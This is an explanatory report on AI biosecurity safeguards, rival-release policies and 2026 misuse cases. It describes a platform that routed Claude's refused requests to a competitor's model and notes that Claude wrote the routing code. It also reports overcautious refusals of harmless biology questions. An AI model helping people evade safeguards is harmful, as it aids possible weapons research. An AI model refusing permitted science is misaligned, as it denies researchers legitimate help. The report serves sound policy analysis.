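A thief who copied the model's files could run it without the classifiers, so Anthropic also strengthened its security. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Eight days before the release, the company had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came mostly from many people gaining access without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

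### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contain similar thresholds.

| Company | Help that calls for extra safeguards | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining and using known weapons | Tools available in 2023 |
| OpenAI ("High") | Meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
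| Google DeepMind ("CBRN uplift level 1") | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI treats its GPT-5.5 model as "High" in biology, according to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI also has a "Critical" level for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could do all the work themselves through connected equipment. It says it would halt development of such a model until it had worked out what safeguards were needed.

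Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches it, the company examines how close the model is to the full threshold and draws up a response. It may move the alert threshold if it decides the danger is still distant. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the full one, and that Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards. In April 2026 the company introduced a lower level for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm.

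All three companies compare their models with the tools of an earlier period or with no generative AI, so a rival's new release does not change whether a model crosses the threshold. But it can change which safeguards the model's developer then considers necessary.

### Later Claude models and the higher threshold

Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to give novices significant help with known weapons. It took this position on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and, according to the model's system card, on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It is harder to tell whether the models cross a higher threshold, for new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model would cross that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

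Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from new weapons as low but very uncertain. In June the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

Anthropic had changed the definition a month earlier. In 2025 the higher threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately funded state programme, for example by speeding up its existing work. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace a scarce specialist. The change also made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because the February report had described harm far beyond that of Covid-19. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to match the danger more closely. Even so, given its finding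 about Mythos 5, the model might have met the 2025 threshold. Redefining a threshold as a company's models approach it gives the public less warning than leaving it unchanged.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyses major AI releases, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

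One reason to share this doubt is that tests become less informative as models improve. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average on a virology troubleshooting test before Opus 4 came out, so Anthropic learned little when Opus 4 beat it too. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous Mythos model, found no new automated test for the higher threshold since May 2026. It recommends that Anthropic develop new tests with other organisations, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

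Adding safeguards before the tests are conclusive, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, reduces the harm if a warning comes late. But this works only if the same safeguards would be adequate after a jump in capability, and Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for models past the higher threshold.

### The cost of safeguards

Classifiers use extra computing power, although Anthropic describes the amount as moderate. They also block some harmless questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to switch the user to an older, weaker model. This gives a biologist who pays for the best model a reason to try a competitor.

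Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio find both kinds of failure across the industry, with some models freely giving out dangerous information and others refusing ordinary science questions. They argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. Their benchmark has 398 requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer. They would allow verified scientists to get answers to 149 of the 398. If companies can make their safeguards this precise, they will lose fewer customers by using them.

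Better classifiers would still leave a free-rider problem like the one in DNA screening, because a company pays for its safeguards while everyone benefits, including its competitors. An attack traced to its model could ruin the company, which gives it some selfish reason to be careful. But it would bear far less than the full harm of an epidemic that killed millions, so it has too little reason to spend money preventing one.

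Spending on safeguards achieves less when a rival leaves an equally capable model unguarded, because an attacker can use that model instead. Google acknowledges in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the industry adopts them broadly.

### What the companies would do about a careless rival

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

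In its own plans, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those introduced with Opus 4 for any model that could help novices with known biological weapons. For models past the higher threshold, it would apply these protections to a wider range of uses. If a rival released a model without safeguards, the current policy would still not allow Anthropic to switch off its classifiers. Anthropic might, however, go ahead with a more dangerous model without meeting the stricter standard it recommends for everyone.

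If Anthropic justifies such a decision partly by arguing that it adds little to an already high industry-wide risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The trust can also request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

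Anthropic has also promised to delay models in two circumstances. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at the frontier can make such a case, it will wait until its own case matches theirs. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger them.

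In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and conclude that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to shifts in the industry.

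Google's framework gives the company more discretion. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and poorly guarded, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. The same reasoning can justify weaker security against theft. The framework does not require Google to disclose that it has relied on this argument, or to keep its protections stronger than those of its weakest rival. The April 2026 version applies the same kind of assessment to the new, lower level.

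### The dispute over these clauses

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful company paused while others continued. In its view, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This argument serves Anthropic's interest in continuing to sell models, but it could still be correct.

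Competition from rivals is a much more persuasive reason not to halt development than to remove classifiers. A company can run classifiers and still compete, as Anthropic has done since 2025. The case for relaxing biological safeguards has to be that they no longer achieve much. If an equally capable model is available without restrictions, blocking a biologist's question harms research and may barely hinder an attacker.

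But a company may be unable to judge this well. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to assess its competitors' models. Another model without safeguards can also add risk when one already exists, because it may be easier to use or may reach more people.

The increases in risk that companies dismiss as marginal can also compound quickly. If five companies, one after another, release models that each raise the risk by 10%, together they raise it by 61%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer does little to prevent this, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. Its condition about overall risk would help more if OpenAI counts the effect of other companies following its example.

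People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky, points out that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many close observers think Anthropic did break its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

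GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* narrowly sides with Anthropic, arguing that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping commitments it will not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. This is less of a concern in biology than in other areas because Anthropic has set an unconditional minimum there, but the company can still rewrite that minimum with its board's approval.

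### What the law requires

Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide whether each leading developer has made an adequate case for safety. Existing laws only partly provide for this.

The EU's AI Act applies to each developer regardless of what its rivals do. Since August 2025, developers that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties also cover models whose files are released openly. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026).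 The Act does not specify classifiers or any other particular safeguard for biology, so the protection it provides depends largely on what the Commission accepts as adequate.

In the United States, the main duties come from state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers must also publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the Californian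 and European rules.

California's law lets the state enforce a company's published policy but leaves the content largely to the company. A developer that wanted to weaken its safeguards because a rival was careless could rewrite its policy, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the EU, the same developer would still have to reduce the risks from its own model, and the Commission could reject the argument that a rival's model was just as dangerous.

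## Requests refused by one model and sent to another: the Claude cases of 2026

The clauses about careless rivals assume that people refused by one company's model can use another's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a business that made this switch automatically for its customers. The report came out on 10 September and covers misuse, from hacking to fraud, that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on biology describes five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform.

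Nothing in the report suggests that any of these people was a terrorist. They were working scientists who used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, and several had links to a state. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a refusal than of bioterrorism.

### The five cases

| User | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Platform reselling AI access to dozens of life scientists | Edited research documents and wrote code for the platform | Blocked the original request; the platform sent refused requests to a competitor's model |
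| Researcher working on a virus | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Customer of another reseller | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build research software | Largely did not interfere |
| Researcher in a national programme | Helped with several projects and their progress reports | Largely did not interfere |

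The first case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for dual-use research on a virus, along with every related exchange. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, a combination that worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Its developers knew that refusals annoyed these customers, so they designed the platform to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

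Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again within weeks, and its customers could still reach Claude. The operator also changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Meanwhile the virus research continued, and although the classifier had stopped one request, Claude helped edit documents from the project.

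Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company did not name the competitor's model or say whether it answered. The case therefore shows that someone built a system to get around refusals and that paying customers wanted it, but not that the scientists obtained any help Claude had withheld.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about dual-use research on another virus. Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all of the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

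This case is the best evidence in the report that a refusal can limit the help someone gets even when the project continues. But the assessment of that help is Anthropic's own, and "clerical" seems too modest for work that included designing studies and prioritising experiments. Anthropic also cannot see what the researcher may have asked other companies' models.

In the remaining cases, the safeguards mostly let the work proceed. The classifiers target novices and known weapons, but these users were trained scientists doing research with plausible medical uses. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, that was as relevant to weakening a virus as to strengthening one. Volz's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and McPhillips's, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts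 to use AI to develop bioweapons*, therefore fit the first case better than the others, in which Anthropic banned the users only after Claude had helped them.

The five cases are also a selection. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many, so the report does not show how common such cases are.

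### Weapons research or ordinary science?

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, read the report before its release and told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber says that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and he wants AI companies to deny those countries' researchers access to models this capable. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also read the report in advance and considers it real-world evidence that bad actors are covertly trying to use AI to build more harmful pathogens.

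Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research in the first case into a weapon, though he finds such work at a military institution concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the cases are not enough to infer a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that the pathogens involved already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armed forces also have defensive reasons to study them, and the US military funds some of this research to protect its troops. To judge whether work belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and at other evidence that the country has an active programme.

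Outsiders cannot do this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It has a good reason, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them, but readers must therefore rely on the company's account. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that news outlets were repeating claims "that cannot be verified". Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but Volz does not say whether they saw any of the underlying conversations.

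The secrecy is weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it could also come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that American and European scientists already get.

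Anthropic anticipates part of this argument by noting that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist's good intentions are therefore little reassurance about what a state will do with the results. But the same could be true of almost any infectious disease laboratory, so the point does not help identify the dangerous ones.

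Weber's description goes beyond the published evidence. His proposal could still be right, because a government could later misuse research its scientists began for good reasons. But the proposal would block a lot of harmless work if most of the users are civilians, as the 30-day review suggests.

### The unilateralist's curse

Each AI company decides alone what its models will refuse, but a single company's answer can undo the refusals of all the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a general form of this problem. It considers several people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take an action that would affect everyone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. If the action is in fact harmful, most people will hold back,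 but it will still happen if even one person is too optimistic. The action therefore goes ahead more often than it should, and adding more people makes this worse.

The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have overestimated what the item was worth. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) uses this comparison to introduce the idea. Schubert (2022) gives examples such as leaking information about weapons technologies and deciding to introduce rabbits to Australia. The problem arises even when everyone involved means well. AI companies also compete for customers, which gives some of them a selfish reason to answer requests that others refuse.

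Refusals can quickly lose their effect when someone can take the same request to several models. If ten equally able models each refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Someone who tries them all has about a 40% chance of getting an answer, compared with 5% for someone who tries only one. To bring that 40% down to 5%, each model would have to refuse about 99.5% of the time.

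Real models break these assumptions in ways that shift the result in different directions. Their refusals are correlated because developers train on similar material and worry about similar dangers. All of the models will probably refuse an obviously dangerous request, and several may answer a subtle one, so unanimous refusals are more common than the calculation suggests. If all ten models refused exactly the same requests, trying more than one would not help, and the refusal rate would stay at 95%.

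Models also differ in how often they refuse, which can matter much more. If nine models each refuse 95% of requests and the tenth refuses only 20%, the chance that all ten refuse a given request falls to about 13%, assuming independence. A user who knows which model is permissive can go straight to it, as the reseller platform arranged for its customers, making the other nine refusal rates irrelevant.

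The difference is greater for someone who needs a series of answers. If ten models each refuse 95% of the time, the chance of getting all five of five separate requests answered is about 1%, but it rises to about 50% if one of the ten is permissive. One careless developer can therefore do more damage than many careful ones who make occasional mistakes.

Models also differ in ability, so refusals by better models still do some good when the permissive one is much weaker. The second Claude case fits this pattern, although the weaker models there were Anthropic's own.

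The gap in ability may not last, because developers can narrow it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing this with Claude without permission. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, because general reasoning skills carry over. The new model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but this effect would matter for safety regardless of who reported it.

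The calculation also leaves out the risk of getting caught. A refused request can alert the company, and in the first case one led investigators to the whole platform. A user who tries ten models gives several companies a chance to notice. That chance disappears once the user knows which model to ask, or runs an open-weight model privately.

### Too few refusals or too many

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Schubert lists some ways to follow it, such as deciding as a group, talking to others before acting, or deferring to what others believe or do. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent would be an agreed minimum list of requests that every model refuses.

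Deferring to others can also be dangerous. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without wider consent, and complains that people often invoke the curse to stop others from doing something that might cause harm. If every company had to refuse whatever the strictest one refused, the curse would work in reverse, because the most pessimistic judgement would decide the outcome. A single overcautious company could then deny scientists useful help everywhere.

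bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small example of such overcaution. A researcher and a molecular biologist gave several models a question about a technique for analysing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The biologist, who had written the question, gave two of the open-weight models 85% and Opus 5 75%. One question and one grader cannot establish which model is best for biology. But in this instance, going elsewhere got the researchers a good answer to a harmless question.

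Anthropic has adjusted its safeguards in response to such problems. In August 2026 it cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% but kept them for dual-use work such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that Fable models will keep blocking professional biology and drug development questions for now. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* notes that some developers' policies are also slowing public access to AI agents that operate biological tools.

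When a scientist turns to a rival, whether out of frustration or to hide something, the first company can no longer see the work. Excessive refusals can therefore make misuse harder to detect, because they give people with legitimate projects a reason to use services like the reseller platform, which would otherwise have far fewer customers.

### Identity checks and trusted-user programmes

In dual-use research, a vaccine developer and a weapons scientist can send a classifier the same request. Anthropic concludes from its cases that a classifier alone cannot allow the beneficial work and prevent the harm. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, in which a company checks who its users are and where they work before lifting some of the blocks. It also wants companies to keep enough data about how people use their models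 to recognise misuse later.

OpenAI already runs several such schemes. Its *Life science research special access program* is open to selected institutions with a service agreement. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. In May 2026 the company offered GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In October it extended sponsored access to eligible academic laboratories.

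These programmes should work best against the people who dominate the GovAI model's AI scenario, because a science graduate with no laboratory and no employer to vouch for them would struggle to qualify. Companies could keep strict blocks for the general public while still helping established researchers, who would have less reason to look for a permissive competitor.

Access checks offer much less protection against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have passed any check of employment or purpose. The quality of the check matters too. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* require customers to vouch for the information on their application forms. This gives OpenAI grounds to act against someone who lies, but OpenAI still needs to verify the answers.

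State scientists are the hardest group to assess. The researcher whom Anthropic restricted to weaker models worked in what the company called a credible institutional context, so a credential check might have counted in their favour. A company could exclude whole countries, as Weber wants, but the scientists used Claude even though Anthropic already did not serve their regions. Vetting each user would be harder to evade than a regional ban, because it is easier to fake a location than a laboratory with a publication record. Excluded scientists would still have strong reason to use another company's model.

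Trusted access can also be unfair to people who do legitimate work but lack the right affiliation, such as independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries. Some of them work where outbreaks are most likely to begin. A company that vets its own customers has little commercial reason to spend time on small applicants, so the people with the fewest alternatives may be hurt most.

### Sharing intelligence between rivals

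No company can see all of a project that someone has divided between several models. Anthropic saw that the platform was sending requests elsewhere, but only the competitor could see the answers. If companies tell one another about such operations, the second company can look for requests that would seem harmless on their own. Anthropic passed its findings to the affected companies.

Sharing warnings requires less of competitors than adopting a common standard for refusals. A company that receives a warning can investigate without slowing down its products or revealing how its models work, and each company benefits from what the others discover. But the recipient does not have to act on a warning, and may reasonably think that the accused customers are doing ordinary science. Companies also have to be careful when sharing personal information, because a mistaken report could get an innocent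 researcher banned by several companies at once.

The platform's quick return shows that a ban achieves little when the operator can come back. Even so, the investigation produced information that governments may not have had. Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see signs of dangerous research before governments do, which could leave time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. This early warning depends on companies continuing to look for such signs and on users staying with the companies that do.

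Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins credited Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases, but wrote in a post quoted by Gounder that these efforts were voluntary. No US government policy requires assessing the most powerful models for biological risks to national security. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that such reviews are taking place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, is one candidate to lead them.

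A compulsory review would address the unilateralist's curse more directly than better safeguards at the most careful companies would, because it could raise the standards of the least careful ones. But American rules would not bind a foreign developer that offers its model only abroad, and the platform's customers were outside the United States.

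## An open-weight release judged against a rival: Reflection's Beam and Kimi K3

Bans, identity checks and shared warnings all depend on a company running its own model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and determined users can remove the safeguards. The developer therefore has to judge the danger before release.

In November 2026 the US company Reflection judged Beam, its first open-weight model, against other open models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out to show that Beam adds no risk beyond what those models already pose. For a trial with novices, Reflection chose to compare Beam with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made available to download on 27 July.

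### Reflection's trial

None of the 20 participants had a scientific education or had studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus in a laboratory, but nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but most of the difference came from one person. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been 1.1.

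Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. It sees slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, but says it can only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial does not fully support even that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI. However, the many zeros suggest that people with no training get little from either model in five hours.

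The average may also be the wrong measure, because a single capable attacker could cause an epidemic. If one novice in ten could write a much better plan with Beam, a group of ten would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of including none. And the participants were not the science graduates who account for most of the risk in the GovAI model's AI scenario.

Reflection treats the trial as only one piece of evidence. It also gave Beam and 12 other open models several biology tests, and these results are less reassuring. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. Beam's score was the highest of the 13 models, although four others scored at least 60%. On a virology troubleshooting test, Beam scored 52%, Kimi K3 50.5%, and experts 21.1%.

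Based on this evidence, Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". The rating means that, compared with similar open models, Beam does not materially expand the threat or help attackers more than defenders. A dangerous model could receive the same rating if those models were equally dangerous.

Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse from the general public, the second-highest rate among the 13 models. Such refusals may deter casual misuse but offer little protection against someone who alters the model. Reflection describes no tests of an altered version of Beam in its account of its biology testing. OpenAI did test altered versions of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in 2025, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

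### The case for marginal risk, and how small steps add up

Reflection's approach has wide support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness against the alternatives already available. This comparison avoids blaming a release for dangers that would exist without it. If Kimi K3 gives an attacker everything that Beam could, withholding Beam would protect nobody and would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model.

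Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk compound. If ten developers release models one after another, and each raises the risk by 5% over the model before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Together, though, they raise the risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A yearly epidemic probability that started at 0.3%, the median in the expert survey, would end at about 0.49%.

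A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. If developers had agreed never to exceed the starting level by more than 20%, the fourth release would break the limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines in their capability thresholds, but Reflection's rating uses a moving one, so an unusually reckless release by one company would make it easier for every later model to qualify as "Limited".

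Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that measuring marginal risk requires a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Kimi K3 was the strongest of the 13 models on two tests of general biology, so using it as the baseline favoured Reflection. The choice is reasonable if attackers can use Kimi K3. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Beam is less than a fifth of that size, so people who could not run Kimi K3 privately may be able to run Beam. A trial that gives every participant a working model cannot measure this difference in access.

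Zhang proposes that before testing, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including the person's skills, knowledge, money and time. Reflection did some of this by specifying a novice with five hours. A fuller description would have made it easier to see which attackers the trial left out.

### A model of whom withholding delays

Withholding a model protects people only if it delays someone dangerous. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyses this problem mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing a model, copying it through distillation or using a foreign release. Defenders can also look for substitutes, but often have fewer ways to get them. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and mostly use whatever is publicly available.

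The main variable is the rate λ at which a group finds an adequate substitute. If a developer withholds its model, the probability that the group has a substitute after *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Immediate release raises this probability to 100%, so it adds e^(−λ*t*). Commey multiplies this by how useful the model is to the group. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. For opportunistic adversaries, it is close to zero. After one year, and before adjusting for usefulness, the results are:

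| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Very long | Close to 0% | Almost 100 percentage points |

Commey proves that withholding a model leaves sophisticated adversaries with better access than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. In that case, releasing the model adds more to the defenders' abilities, provided it is equally useful to both groups. If defenders find substitutes faster, the result reverses. In one of Commey's examples, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' abilities as to the defenders'.

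This does not settle whether to release a model, because release also helps opportunistic adversaries and cannot be undone. Commey therefore compares the total benefits and harms of four policies:

- keeping the model under the developer's control;
- giving it to selected defenders first and to everyone later;
- releasing it openly with safeguards;
- releasing it openly with minimal restrictions.

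With the baseline values, giving defenders the model first does best, and open release with safeguards is a close second. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, continued control is best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as open release with safeguards. Continued control was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, compared with 38.2% in the highest quarter.

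Biology probably belongs towards the high end. AI companies worry about novices and science graduates, who resemble Commey's opportunistic adversaries, the group that gains most from a release, and one successful attack could kill millions. Commey's practical examples come mainly from cybersecurity, where most single attacks do far less damage and a defender can sometimes fix a weakness within days.

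Biological defences are also slow to deploy, which makes a head start for defenders less valuable. In Commey's baseline, selected defenders need an average of 0.4 years to put protection in place. With a one-year head start, they have about a 70% chance of finishing before both the public release and the point at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. If protection took two years on average, as it might for a new vaccine, the chance would fall to about 26%.

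The model makes the strong assumptions that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that one group's success does not affect the other's. The publication of Kimi K3 violated the last assumption by making a substitute available to everyone at once. Commey describes the numerical values as illustrative and leaves the user to set a value for the harm a catastrophe would cause. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for deciding whether to release a particular AI model.

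Withholding Beam would delay hardly anyone if each group could already use Kimi K3 or something similar. This argument is much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, because opportunistic adversaries would have no substitute.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best closed and open models determines how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from becoming widely available. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, as Commey reports. Between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses data from late 2025 and a broader set of tests, put the gap at less than a year.

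The institute's estimate comes from cybersecurity tasks, and the gap in biology could differ. Some evidence suggests it is small. Zhang reports that in August 2025 the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing the gpt-oss model could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk, even though it did not reach the company's threshold.

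Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in May 2025. If open models were six to ten months behind in biology, they reached a similar level between November 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's classifiers would then have given less than a year of protection, except against people who could not find or run the open models.

A gap in test scores also doesn't measure the time an attacker needs. Someone has to obtain a model, get it running and put its answers to use, and Commey notes that no one has reliably measured any of these delays. The laboratory trial with novices shows that good answers may not lead to practical success.

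### The case for openness

Open models let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, repeat its tests and look for flaws without the developer's permission. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading edge.

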